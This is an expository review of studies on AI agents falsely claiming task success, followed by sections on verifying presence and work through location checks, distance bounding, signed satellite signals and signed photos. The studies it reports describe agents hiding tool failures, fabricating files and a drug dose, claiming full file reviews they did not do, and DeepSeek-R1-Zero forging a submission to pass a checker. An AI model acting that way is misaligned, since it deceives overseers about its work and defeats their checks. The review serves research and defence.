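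Bai and colleagues checked each grasp and placement against a post-condition, using camera measurements and the robot's own readings. The checks agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time. When the system told Claude Code which actions had failed, the share of failed episodes that it claimed as successes fell from 87.5% (14 of 16) to 81.2% (13 of 16). When the system also retried those actions automatically, the share fell to 75.0% (15 of 20). These changes are smaller than they look, because each condition had only 60 episodes. With automatic retries, the share fell only because more episodes failed, while the number of false claims rose from 14 to 15.

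Bai and colleagues conclude that checks on single actions can't replace a check on the whole task. For example, a robot can set down every domino upright and still leave a gap that stops the chain.

Two other approaches had modest effects at best. In RoboARCade, an interface that let agents inspect the scene from many angles and preview movements lowered the rate of false claims by 4 or 5 points. Written warnings may have even less effect. Agents in RoboARCade made false claims even though the instructions told them that a declaration was final and that they should check the scene first. When Chen and colleagues removed VIGIL's warnings about claiming success from appearances, B changed by at most 4.8 points in any of 20 model configurations, although B is only an indirect measure of false claims.

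### Why the rates differ

In all four studies, a program scored the simulated outcome using information the agents could not see, so differences in scoring are unlikely to explain much of the spread. The conditions under which the agents reported varied much more.

| Study | What the agent could see | How the agent could end the task | Rate of false success claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One camera image per step | A report with a status, including "fail" | 8–87% of failed episodes (ten models) |
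| Bai and colleagues | Several cameras, with depth and object detection | Separate commands for "complete" and "give up" | 71–82% of failed episodes |
| Lyu and colleagues | Several cameras without depth, and contact readings | One command, with success marked true or false | 15–34% of failed attempts (three strongest agents) |
| Sharma and colleagues | Several cameras with depth | A final command for a task the agent believes complete | 24–39% of attempted subtasks |

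The results for GPT-6 Astra running in Codex come closest to a fair comparison of RUIBench and CodeActionBench. It succeeded in about 72% of RUIBench episodes and 73% of CodeActionBench attempts, so overall difficulty was similar. But it claimed success on 70.9% of its RUIBench failures and only 15.0% of its CodeActionBench failures. Time limits can't explain this gap, because it left only 3 of its 20 CodeActionBench failures without a claim. Twenty failures is a small sample, but chance alone is unlikely to produce so large a difference.

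The form of the report is a more likely explanation, though this is an inference that none of the four studies tested. In CodeActionBench, the agent ends every task with the same command and uses it to state whether the task succeeded or failed. In RUIBench, the agent has to report failure with a separate command, "give up", which sounds more like abandoning the task than describing its result. An agent that has done what it can may therefore be more likely to choose "complete". To test this, researchers would have to give one agent the same tasks with both kinds of ending.

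RoboARCade's instructions make it even harder for an agent to end a task honestly. They mention only one final command, for when the agent believes the task is complete, and state that its work will be graded only if it uses that command. An agent that knows it has failed can keep trying until its budget runs out, or it can declare success.

An option to admit failure is clearly not enough by itself to prevent false reports of success. Every task in VIGIL includes this option, but Claude Sonnet 4 still reported 87% of its failures as successes. A detailed report format can also cause errors that have little to do with what happened in the physical world. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a small model tested in VIGIL, got every question about an object's state wrong because it kept answering "success" or "fail" instead of the required "open" or "closed".

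Time limits help explain why the rates are low for weaker agents, because an agent that is cut off makes no claim, true or false. This is why the rate is only 15.1% across the nine CodeActionBench combinations and 8% for InternVL in VIGIL. With more time, some of those attempts would have succeeded and others would have ended in a claim, but it is unknown how many of the claims would have been false. In RUIBench, both agents claimed success in more than 90% of all episodes, so few failures ended without a claim.

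Task difficulty mainly affects the false-claim rate, the share of success reports that are false. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 53% of its failures in VIGIL as successes, while Claude Code did so for 82.1% of its failures in RUIBench. But 33% of Gemini's success reports were false, compared with 26.0% of Claude Code's, because Gemini failed much more often.

How often agents report a failed task as done probably also depends on the kind of failure. One assembly task in RoboARCade has a tolerance of 0.6 millimetres, and a beam that misses by slightly more can look perfectly placed. In RUIBench, a T-shirt that is two centimetres out of line is off by only about eight pixels in the camera image. It should be easier for an agent to notice that it never reached the object, and in 280 of the 491 CodeActionBench failures there was no confirmed arrival at the right spot. But hard-to-see errors can't fully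 explain false reports, because many of the false claims in VIGIL came when the agent had made no progress on the task.

### What simulation leaves out

The only physical trials in the four studies are 650 episodes that Bai and colleagues ran with a real robot arm. Both agents attempted five of the study's tasks in five layouts each, using all 13 interfaces, and a human operator judged every outcome. Claude Code succeeded in 39.4% of these episodes, down from 80.0% on the same five tasks in simulation, and Codex succeeded in 56.9%, down from 75.4%.

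Bai and colleagues give no false-claim rate for the real robot, but they describe one false claim. Claude Code wrote a program that placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them, and then declared the task complete. In one run on the first layout, the agent used a program and finished after 5 replies, but only one domino fell, sideways. When it moved the arm one command at a time on the same layout, it took 27 replies and the whole chain toppled.

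Nobody has measured how often the agents claimed success after failing on the real robot. If each did so for the same share of its failures as in simulation, about 56% of Claude Code's success reports and about 35% of Codex's would have been false. The true figures could be higher, because real grasps slip and the cameras' estimates of an object's position differed by up to 1.5 centimetres, which gives an agent worse evidence to judge from. They could also be lower, because a task that goes badly wrong may be easier to recognise as a failure.

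CodeActionBench also uses a single fixed scene for each task, so it can't measure how reports change when the lighting is poor or the table is cluttered. In all four simulated tests, the episode ends with the agent's report or soon after, and no customer complains about a false one. It is hard to know which way this biases the results because the agents, unlike the couriers in Shanghai, also had no pay at stake.

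All of these tests use agents that have a real or simulated body and can look at their own work. The largest omission is tool-using agents that order a parcel or hire a technician and have to report on something they never saw.

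## Mistake, unsupported guess or deception

Suppose an agent reports fitting a new filter, and the property manager later finds the old one still in the rooftop unit. The manager needs to know what caused the false report, because different causes need different fixes. The agent may have looked at the filter and misread what it saw. It may have reported success without looking. Or it may have had evidence that the job had failed and reported success anyway.

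| Explanation | What happened on the roof | What would identify it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The agent took a dim photo and mistook the old filter for a new one | Other judges make the same error from the same photo, or the agent corrects its report when it gets a clearer one | Better sensing |
| Unsupported guess | A ready-made skill returned "finished", and the agent reported success without taking a photo | The log contains no view of the filter between the last action and the report | A compulsory check |
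| Deception | The agent noted that the panel had jammed, then reported a new filter | The log shows that the agent registered the failure, or its report changes with the reward while the evidence stays the same | Different training or incentives |

"Deception" here describes behaviour and doesn't imply humanlike intentions. Evidence of failure among the agent's inputs isn't enough to establish it, because an agent can receive a clear photo and still misread it. In RUIBench, a fresh judge recognised most of the failures behind the false claims, so Bai and colleagues could rule out unreadable images in those cases, but not misreading by the agent. The same uncertainty applies to the zero-progress claims that Chen and colleagues recorded in VIGIL.

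### Planning with objects that aren't there

Embodied agents can be wrong about their surroundings even when they are given a written description of them. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models a household task and a written list of the objects in a simulated home. The models had to turn the task into a formal goal, such as "soap inside washing machine", for other software to plan around. In the hardest condition, the researchers replaced the list with one from an unrelated scene that contained nothing the task needed, so the right response was to set no goal.

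In one of the two simulators, GPT-4o's goals still included 61% of the missing objects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 40% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's 20%. The rates were much lower in the other simulator, where the instructions describe simpler actions. Poor vision can't explain these errors, because the models were given accurate text lists. In a smaller test of three models that could read images, replacing the picture of a scene with a list lowered the error rate by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

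Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. In one example, the researchers warned the model not to bump into a printer, though the scene had none, and counted the goal "don't touch the printer" as a hallucination. A model may also name a washing machine because the instruction mentions one, without having concluded that the scene contains one. Failing to remove objects after a correction is harder to excuse. When the researchers told three smaller models which of the objects they had named were absent, the revised goals still included 25% to 42% of the missing objects.

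A model could avoid inventing objects and still make a poor plan. When asked to turn on a washing machine that wasn't there, one model set the goal of turning on the shower instead. HEAL evaluates only plans, so it can't show whether a robot that turned on the shower would have reported starting the laundry.

### Hiding a failure from the user

To test whether agents hide failures, researchers must make sure the agents encounter some. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, did this mainly by disabling tools and asking for files that didn't exist. They gave 11 models 200 office-style tasks of five types, on subjects such as medicine and economics. A judge model read each final response and decided whether the agent had disclosed the problem.

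| Problem | What counted as hiding it | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | Answering without mentioning the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | Answering without mentioning the gap | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Using the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
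| There is no tool for downloading the file | Not reporting the failed download | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
| The file doesn't exist online | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

When the file to be downloaded did not exist, the agents wrote a fake file and passed it off as the download in 45% of cases on average. Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if its response or the fake file contained any hint that the content was made up.

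The researchers define deception as a final report that looks more successful than what actually happened. That definition would include honest mistakes, so the set-up of each task matters. An agent is unlikely to misread an error message from a broken tool. But an agent that reads an irrelevant file has to notice that the answer is missing, and some of the 76.4% may not have. The logs are more direct evidence. In one of ten cases that the researchers selected, the agent's search for a drug dose returned "Dose found: None", and it then gave the user a specific dose. But ten selected cases can't show how often this happens.

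All 11 models are now old. One of them, GPT-5, reported every failed download when the file didn't exist, which Guo and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's training against deception. But when the download tool was missing, GPT-5 left out the failure in 72.5% of cases, which is about average.

Small changes to the instructions greatly lowered the share of hidden failures for three models. Removing the requirement to answer in a fixed format lowered it by 22 to 40 percentage points. Explicitly telling the models not to guess and to report problems lowered it by 33 to 48 points, though it remained between 25% and 50%.

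In the version they presented at ICML 2026, Guo and colleagues also gave agents a dedicated tool for reporting failure. The share of hidden failures fell from 92.5% to 25% when the reading tool was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing. The agents faced the same tool faults with and without the reporting tool, so a lack of evidence can't account for the change. The result supports the idea that the form of the report matters, and the experiment is close to the one needed to explain why GPT-6 Astra admitted more of its failures in CodeActionBench than in RUIBench.

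### Reporting without checking

An unsupported guess is the easiest of the three to identify, because the log either contains a relevant observation or doesn't. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was booking flights in a web browser. After a click, it didn't capture the resulting page, but wrote that it could see the reservation details. It then added two flights to the user's calendar and reported that the booking was complete. The booking may have gone through, but the agent had no way of knowing.

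A case in Shapira, Wendler and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos* (2026) is harder to classify. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts and could run commands on their own virtual machines. One researcher emailed an agent a fictional password, asked it to keep the secret, and later asked it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting messages, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own email setup instead. It then claimed that the secret was gone. The agent's owner later found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

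The agent may have mistaken its local setup for the mailbox, or it may have assumed that the reset had worked. It had also wiped the software it could have used to check. Shapira and colleagues mention several reports that the system's state contradicted, but they collected cases to show what can go wrong and don't give rates.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) does measure how often agents overclaim, and it covers newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The researchers asked agents to review folders of files and compared each final report with a log of what the agent had read. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even so, the agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs they explicitly claimed a full review, and in another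 27.5% they didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file.

False reports are common in ordinary use too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of them. That figure includes both claims that contradict the agent's records and claims that go beyond what the records support, so it doesn't separate deception from guessing.

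### What software tasks can show about physical ones

HEAL concerns physical tasks, but its models only set goals. The studies of hidden failures and unchecked reports used files, emails, web pages and program code. Software tasks are good for showing that agents report success after an unmistakable failure, because an error message needs little interpretation and the log can record every file an agent opened.

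The software studies can't show how often a robot would do the same. A slipping grasp may produce no error message, and much of a robot's log is images that the robot could honestly misread. The findings probably apply more directly to an agent that orders a filter online, because it would learn of a declined payment in text, much as the agents in the studies learned of a missing file. But none of the studies tested what agents report about a parcel that never arrived.

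### Faking the proof as well

Some agents fake both the report and the evidence that the work was done. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), 13 models worked on multi-step computing tasks while a program logged their commands and recomputed the results. One type of cheating Thaman looked for, sequence manipulation, includes skipping a step and forging a marker to show it was completed.

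In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the script that would check its submission and saw that only a model file and three numbers were required. It then made up plausible numbers and submitted an empty file. The equivalent on the roof would be a photo of someone else's new filter. This can't have been a mistake, because the agent, in its written reasoning, called the shortcut a way to produce "a valid submission" in limited time.

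Cheating rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These rates cover six types of cheating, and sequence manipulation made up 31% of the cases, so forgery was rarer than cheating overall. When Thaman tightened the checks and restricted access to files, the average cheating rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed almost as many tasks as before.

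### Does training teach agents to report success?

Several of these researchers suspect that agents learn false reporting in training. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can't tell whether the work is finished, a convincing false report scores as high as a true one and higher than an admission of failure. Training would then make reports of success more likely whether or not the work is done, and agents would carry the habit into new tasks.

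Graders sometimes reward unfinished physical work. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an agent trained on a nut-assembly task using only scores from a vision-language model. Its scores rose, but it never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found the same problem when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 scored robot learning. The agents in both papers learned movements that looked like progress. Neither paper tested what the agents would have reported.

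Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested directly whether such rewards teach a model to make false claims. In one experiment, a model must say whether a program is correct. The answer "correct" earns a reward *b*, and nobody checks it. The answer "buggy" earns *r*, but only if the model also supplies an input that makes the program fail. When the program is buggy, "correct" is a bluff that always earns *b*, while an honest answer earns *pr* on average, where *p* is the probability that the model finds such an input.

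The training method collects several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a share *q* of the answers are bluffs, the average is *qb* + (1 − *q*)*pr*. An honest answer beats that average by

*pr* − [*qb* + (1 − *q*)*pr*] = *q*(*pr* − *b*).

Honest answers should therefore become more common when *pr* is greater than *b*, and less common when it is smaller. If the model finds a working input 70% of the time, the reward for an honest answer has to be more than 1.43 times the reward for a bluff.

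This rule predicted the results well. No run with *pr* above *b* ended with the model mostly bluffing. Some runs slightly below the threshold recovered, because practice raised *p* before honest answers had disappeared. When the researchers instead rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start but no increase as the model improved, every run below the threshold ended in bluffing. These were small models doing logic, programming and school mathematics, so the exact threshold may not apply to a large model that controls a robot.

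Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) also provide evidence from a large model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing tasks, and another copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards honesty. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise about honesty.

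| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. Breaking a promise isn't the same as sending a false completion report, but the experiment shows how to test for deception by keeping the task the same and changing only what the agent expects to earn.

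Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models offers similar evidence. Both were built from the same base model, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained mainly by reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9% of cases, while DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

If agents learn to claim success where graders can't check, false reports should be most common on tasks that are hard to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs overselling their work mostly on larger and harder tasks. But *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), which compared agents' claims with the state of the apps they were using, found false success more common on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after barely looking around. Neither finding settles whether false reports are most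 common on tasks that are hard to check, because difficulty is only a rough stand-in for how hard a task is to check.

### Could poor perception explain the same results?

An agent that can't tell a new filter from an old one would also send false reports, even if nothing rewarded it for doing so. But poor perception is a weak explanation for many of the software results. The agents that Guo and colleagues tested received their errors as text, and those that Smyth and colleagues tested misreported which files they had read. Poor perception doesn't fit the o3 results either, because the task stayed the same and only the model's expectations about the grader changed.

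Bottman and Oblomkov also examined the internal activity of ten models that had learned to bluff on logic problems. Before this training, they had fitted a simple classifier to each model's internal activity to distinguish true statements from false ones. After training, the classifier's scores had shifted so far that its original cut-off classified most false statements as true. But true and false statements still scored differently, so the models still distinguished them internally, even though they no longer reported the difference.

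Poor perception remains a serious explanation for robots' false reports of success. The fresh judge in RUIBench had only to decide whether the task had succeeded, whereas the agent had also been planning movements and writing programs, and may have overlooked what the judge saw. Poor perception could be the cause even though the RUIBench agents apparently never reported failure after a success. It should also lead agents to mistake some successes for failures, but an agent that does so will probably keep working, so the error seldom reaches the final report.

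Both explanations can be true of the same agent. Poor images may leave it uncertain, and training may determine what it reports when it is uncertain. Researchers could test whether training affects the reports by repeating the o3 experiment with a robot and showing both copies the same images of a failed task. If the reports differed, perception couldn't be the whole explanation.

### An agent that never learned to look

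Suppose a robot's grasps nearly always worked during training. Each camera check took time and earned no reward, so the robot learned to skip it. On the roof, the new filter slips out of the robot's gripper, and the robot reports success without looking. The log shows an unsupported guess, but the robot guessed because of how it was rewarded, a cause that the table at the start of this section links to deception.

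Smyth and colleagues describe how such a habit could form without any reward for false reports. If an agent always does the work it reports in training, the training never distinguishes doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference appears only when the work becomes harder.

The robot is still guessing, because it had no evidence of failure that it could have hidden. Requiring a photo before each report would show whether the missing check was the whole problem. If the robot then admits its failures, the check is enough. If it photographs an empty slot and still reports success, either it can't interpret the photo or its rewards need to change. RUIBench gives some reason to expect the false reports to continue, because its agents received new images after every movement and still claimed success after most failures.

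If the robot reported "Done, and I checked it" instead of just "Done," it would still be guessing about the filter, but it would also be misreporting its own actions, as the agents did when they claimed to have reviewed files they hadn't opened. The manager could catch that false claim without visiting the roof by searching the log for a photo and finding none, provided the robot can't edit the log.

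Changing the rewards is harder than requiring a photo. Bottman and Oblomkov found that when the reward for the honest answer was too large, with *pr* at three times *b*, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A robot with similar rewards might report failures that hadn't happened. OpenAI has tried giving models impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure, according to Smyth and colleagues. The GPT-5.6 models, which came out after that change, still claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs.

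## Proving presence at a place and time

A photo in a robot's log may show that the robot looked at a filter, but the filter could be on another building. A proof of presence is evidence that a particular device was at a particular place at a particular time. It doesn't show that anyone did the work, or who was carrying the device. It is still useful for tasks that must be done on site, because evidence that the device was elsewhere is enough to reject the report.

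### Coordinates are a self-report

A phone's satellite receiver calculates its position, the operating system passes that position to the app, and the app sends it to the platform. Because the worker controls the phone, they can replace the measured position with false coordinates along the way.

He, Liu and Ren (2011), in *Location Cheating*, faked visits on Foursquare, an app that rewarded people for "checking in" at shops and cafés. They checked a test account in to venues in other states while they were in New Mexico and Nebraska, and Foursquare accepted every visit. The account became "mayor" of a landmark in San Francisco, a title that earned free coffee at some businesses. Handaja and Lagesse report in *CAPP* that one user of a Japanese retailer's app set up machines in 2018 that checked in nearly 2.7 million times, collecting about $53,500 in store credit, or two cents a visit.

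False positions can mislead a platform's other users too. Waze, a navigation app, estimates traffic from the positions and speeds that drivers' phones send. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, ran 1,000 imaginary cars from a single server. They simulated the cars driving at 15 miles an hour along a secluded Texas highway in the middle of the night, when no real Waze users were within miles. A traffic jam appeared on the map five minutes later and stayed for the rest of the hour-long test. One imaginary car was enough to create a jam on an empty road. Further tests suggested that imaginary cars could also override real drivers' speeds by outnumbering them, because Waze gave extra weight to the speed of the majority.

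### Impossible journeys

The simplest defence is to check whether a worker's reported movements are possible. Dividing the distance between two reported positions by the time between them gives the minimum speed the worker would have needed. A phone reported in two cities at once fails this check. Foursquare refused rewards to users who moved at what it called "super human speed", and it warned those who checked in at several neighbouring venues in quick succession. Wenbo He and colleagues inferred these rules by experiment and found that they could still report false locations without breaking them.

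Xu, Zheng and Tahoun (2017), in *Detecting Location Fraud in Indoor Mobile Crowdsensing*, tested two checks for false location reports. Volunteers walked around a building and uploaded readings at marked spots, and some of them acted as cheats. One check flagged anyone who would have had to move faster than 10 metres a second, and the other flagged uploads that didn't list the building's Wi-Fi networks. Every record the checks flagged was false, but they caught only 8.9% of the 3,186 false records. Their overall accuracy was 83.4%, while accepting every record would have scored about 82%.

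### Radio surroundings

Xu and colleagues then made fuller use of the radio signals around each phone. Every upload included a fingerprint of the nearby Wi-Fi signal strengths and the magnetic field, both of which vary from room to room. The researchers had no map of the expected fingerprint at each spot, so they had to work out which uploads were true from the uploads themselves.

Their model has two mixtures, each a set of bell-shaped distributions. The first mixture describes true records and has one distribution for each location, since honest readings from the same spot should look alike. The second describes false records and has one distribution for each user, on the assumption that a cheat sends all their fakes from one place, such as home. The model compares how well the two mixtures explain each record:

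probability that the record is true = *βT* / (*βT* + (1 − *β*)*F*)

Here *T* is how likely the fingerprint would be at the claimed location, *F* is how likely it would be at the place where the user is suspected of making fakes, and *β* is the share of the user's records that currently seem true. If *T* is 0.02 and *F* is 0.08, the record has a 20% chance of being true when the user's *β* is 0.5, and an 83% chance when it is 0.95. After scoring every record, the program uses the scores to recalculate the distributions and each user's *β*, and repeats the process until the scores settle.

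The researchers tested the model on data from MobiBee, a treasure-hunt game in which players scanned QR codes around a building. It caught 81.7% of the 8,338 false records. Of the records it flagged, 87.2% were false and the rest, about 1,000, were genuine. All the false records came from two of the five players, so the test covered very few ways of cheating. On the volunteers' data, adding the model to the simple checks raised the share of false records caught from 8.9% to 77.6%. But only 62% of the flagged records were false, so a platform that didn't pay for flagged work would have withheld payment for about 1,500 genuine records.

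Weather readings are much weaker evidence of presence. Handaja and Lagesse trained a program to spot false reports of temperature, humidity and air pressure. A version that used only temperature scored 0.93 against absurd values such as −9,999°C on F1, a standard measure of detection on which 1 is perfect. The two versions that used more kinds of reading scored zero when the fake values were within the normal range for the place.

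### Witnesses

A nearby device can provide evidence of a worker's position, as the students' phones did in ILR and the beacons did for couriers in Shanghai. The worker must not be able to guess what the device broadcasts, so Wang and colleagues proposed a challenge in which the server gives one phone a random string to broadcast as a Wi-Fi network name, and a second phone must report the string it receives. Between two cars on a highway, this worked 98% of the time within 80 metres and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

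Each successful challenge links two phones, and these links form a network. Imaginary phones can't meet real ones, so they can join the network only through real phones that the attacker carries. In a simulation with 10,000 real users and 1,000 imaginary ones, a program ranked users by how closely they were linked to trusted Wi-Fi access points. When all the imaginary users depended on one real phone, nearly all of them ranked at the bottom. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones to make the ranking no better than guesswork. This defence makes it hard to fake many users, but a worker with one real phone and a long history of encounters could still lie about a single visit.

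Like ILR, these schemes fail where nobody is nearby. Restuccia, Saracino and Martinelli (2018), in *Practical Location Validation in Participatory Sensing Through Mobile WiFi Hotspots*, had one phone act as a hotspot and another try to connect to it. All 15 attempts succeeded at 60 metres in the open. Only 4 to 6 attempts in 15 succeeded at 19 metres indoors, with obstacles in between and the two people walking in opposite directions. Fixed witnesses don't depend on passers-by, but someone has to install them. In Helium, a network described in *GPoS* (2025), wireless hotspots check each other's coverage by radio.

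Witnesses can also collude. An accomplice at the site can vouch for an absent worker, or a whole group can stay at home and vouch for each other. Restuccia and colleagues look for workers whom only one other person ever meets directly, and treat both people as malicious if the pattern persists. Two honest workers on a quiet site would show the same pattern. In simulations, the system coped with up to 40% of users faking their positions, but none of the simulated cheats colluded.

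### Timing a reply

Distance bounding relies on the speed of light instead of a witness's honesty. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) credits the method to Brands and Chaum. A trusted device on site, the verifier, sends an unpredictable bit by radio and starts a clock. The worker's device has to send back a bit that depends on the one it received. If the device is at distance *d*, the signal takes *d*/*c* to travel each way, where *c* is now the speed of light. The verifier therefore measures

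t_round = 2*d*/*c* + t_reply,

where t_reply is the time the device actually took to answer. The verifier can't observe t_reply directly. But if t_processing is the shortest time in which the device could have answered, t_reply must be at least that long, so

*d* ≤ *c*(t_round − t_processing)/2.

The result is a maximum distance because a device can always delay its answer and seem farther away than it is. It can't seem nearer than it is unless it answers in less than t_processing, because its signal can't travel faster than light.

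Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so a timing error of one microsecond changes the measured distance by 150 metres. *Low-Power Distance Bounding* (Ranganathan, Danev and Capkun, 2014) describes a system whose devices take about 100 nanoseconds to answer. A cheat with faster hardware could appear up to 15 metres closer than they were. A distant server can't do the timing over the internet, because an uncertainty of 10 milliseconds would make the distance uncertain by 1,500 kilometres.

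A cheat might relay the verifier's signals to a device somewhere else. The detour takes time, which raises the measured bound on the device's distance, but a short relay can go unnoticed if the time limit is generous. A cheat could also give the device's secret key to an accomplice near the verifier, who could answer in its place. Several verifiers can pinpoint a lone cheat, but *Private Proofs of When and Where* (Girish, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) explains that cheats working together from different places can defeat any non-quantum protocol unless it makes further assumptions, such as trusted hardware.

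Ordinary phones are not ready for this. A 2023 Wi-Fi standard includes secure distance measurement, but Antonijević, Etzlinger and colleagues found in *Secure Wi-Fi Ranging Today* (2026) that few devices support it. The standard protects two honest devices from an outsider, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest worker, because each device reports its own send and receive times and can report false ones.

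### Signed satellite signals

Attackers can also make a phone's satellite receiver show the wrong location without touching the phone. The European Space Agency's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026) distinguishes two methods. An attacker can broadcast false signals, or can capture genuine ones and rebroadcast them nearby, which is called meaconing.

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, now adds a digital signature to its navigation message, the data that each satellite sends about itself, so that a receiver can recognise data that did not come from Galileo. This authentication service, OSNMA, became operational on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). ESA reports that the service is free and covers almost the whole world, and that many receivers need only a software update to use it. OSNMA can't stop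 anyone from broadcasting false signals or jamming real ones, and RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) describes Finnish research in which strong jamming degraded the service itself.

A receiver also relies on how long each signal took to arrive, and a signature on the message doesn't authenticate that. A rebroadcast signal could carry a valid signature and still produce the wrong position. Galileo's second service, the Signal Authentication Service, encrypts the signal that receivers use for timing. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* explains that receivers will download code sequences that they can unlock only with keys released later. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) reports that receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used the service to find their position for the first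 time on 16 September 2026. The service must pass validation in 2027 before it becomes operational.

Neither service stops a worker from changing the position after the receiver has calculated it. To prevent that, the worker must be unable to tamper with the receiver or the log. The closest precedent is the tachograph, a tamper-resistant recorder of drivers' hours. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have had to carry one that supports OSNMA.

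### A robot on the wrong floor

A robot can carry a similar recorder. Wang and colleagues considered tamper-proof location hardware impractical for phones because it is expensive and works only if every device has it, but a company that buys a fleet of robots can require it. If the hardware keeps the secret key and signs the log, neither the AI agent nor the robot's operator can easily change the recorded position. A robot can also compare its satellite position with camera images, wheel movements and air pressure. But if the robot's position estimate is wrong, the hardware will sign the wrong position.

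An honest error can also look like fraud. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, five volunteers uploaded readings from the wrong places because some location tags had been moved. The model assigned them *β* values of 0.51 to 0.68, not far above the 0.30 to 0.47 it assigned the cheats. The other volunteers all scored above 0.9.

A robot delivering a parcel to a seventh-floor office could enter the right building, get out of the lift on the sixth floor, where the corridor looks the same, and report the delivery. Its journey would be plausible, and its last signed satellite fix, taken at the entrance, would be correct. Its latitude and longitude would also be right, because the intended office is directly above the one it reached. A phone in the seventh-floor office might also confirm the robot's presence, since Restuccia and colleagues found that phones five metres apart connected through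 a wall every time.

Distance bounding from the seventh-floor office would catch the error only if the distance measurement were very precise. If the floors are four metres apart, a robot one floor directly below the verifier would pass a test for being within ten metres. Even if the limit were under four metres, a timing error of 27 nanoseconds could hide the difference.

A pressure sensor is a simpler solution. Air pressure falls by about half a millibar over four metres, so readings at the entrance and the drop-off point, taken a few minutes apart, should distinguish the sixth floor from the seventh. The overseer has to include the floor in the post-condition, or a report giving only the street address will pass. The signed log should also contain the raw pressure readings, so another program can calculate the floor without relying on the robot's estimate.

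## Evidence that the work was done

A signed log of air pressure can show that a robot reached the seventh floor, but not that it left a parcel there. To verify the delivery, the overseer needs evidence of work, which must link the report to the specific task, actor, place, time and outcome. Each missing link allows a different kind of false report to go undetected.

| Tie | What can happen without it |
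|---|---|
| Task | The technician sends one photo as proof of two separate jobs |
| Actor | The building's caretaker changed the filter, and the technician claims the work |
| Place | The new filter in the photo is in the unit next door |
| Time | The photo dates from last spring, when the present filter was new |
| Outcome | The photo shows a new filter beside the open panel, but the technician never fitted it |

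All five ties have to hold for the same event. A technician could send a location log from the roof, a photo of a new filter in another building and a receipt from a shop, all genuine, while the filter for this job is still in the van.

The ties don't always matter equally. A manager who only wants clean air may not mind who changed the filter. It matters who did the work when the work requires a licence, or when the manager has to decide whom to pay or whether to trust the same technician next time.

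### A code that nobody could know in advance

If the only evidence is a photo of a new filter, the technician could be taking credit for a filter that was already new. Photos taken before and after the work rule this out by showing the change.

The manager's system can tie the photos to a time by sending the technician a random code on arrival, such as 7K4Q, to write on the frame of the new filter. A genuine photo of the code must have been taken after the code was generated and before the photo was uploaded. If the system issues a different code for every job, the code also ties the photo to the task. To tie the photo to the place, the same picture must also show something unique to the unit, such as its serial plate.

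Someone can defeat this check by adding the code to an old photo with an image editor. Image generators have made this easy, and a driver who can fake a doorstep delivery, as in the DoorDash case, can presumably fake four handwritten characters. Asking for a short video that moves from the serial plate to the filter makes the forgery harder but not impossible. Ink on the actual frame stays there, so the next visitor to the roof can look for it.

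### Photos signed by the camera

Another defence is to have the camera sign each photo at capture. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A C2PA file carries a manifest, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a set of signed statements about the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The signature also covers the image, so if the technician adds a code to a signed photo, either the signature no longer matches or the manifest records the edit.

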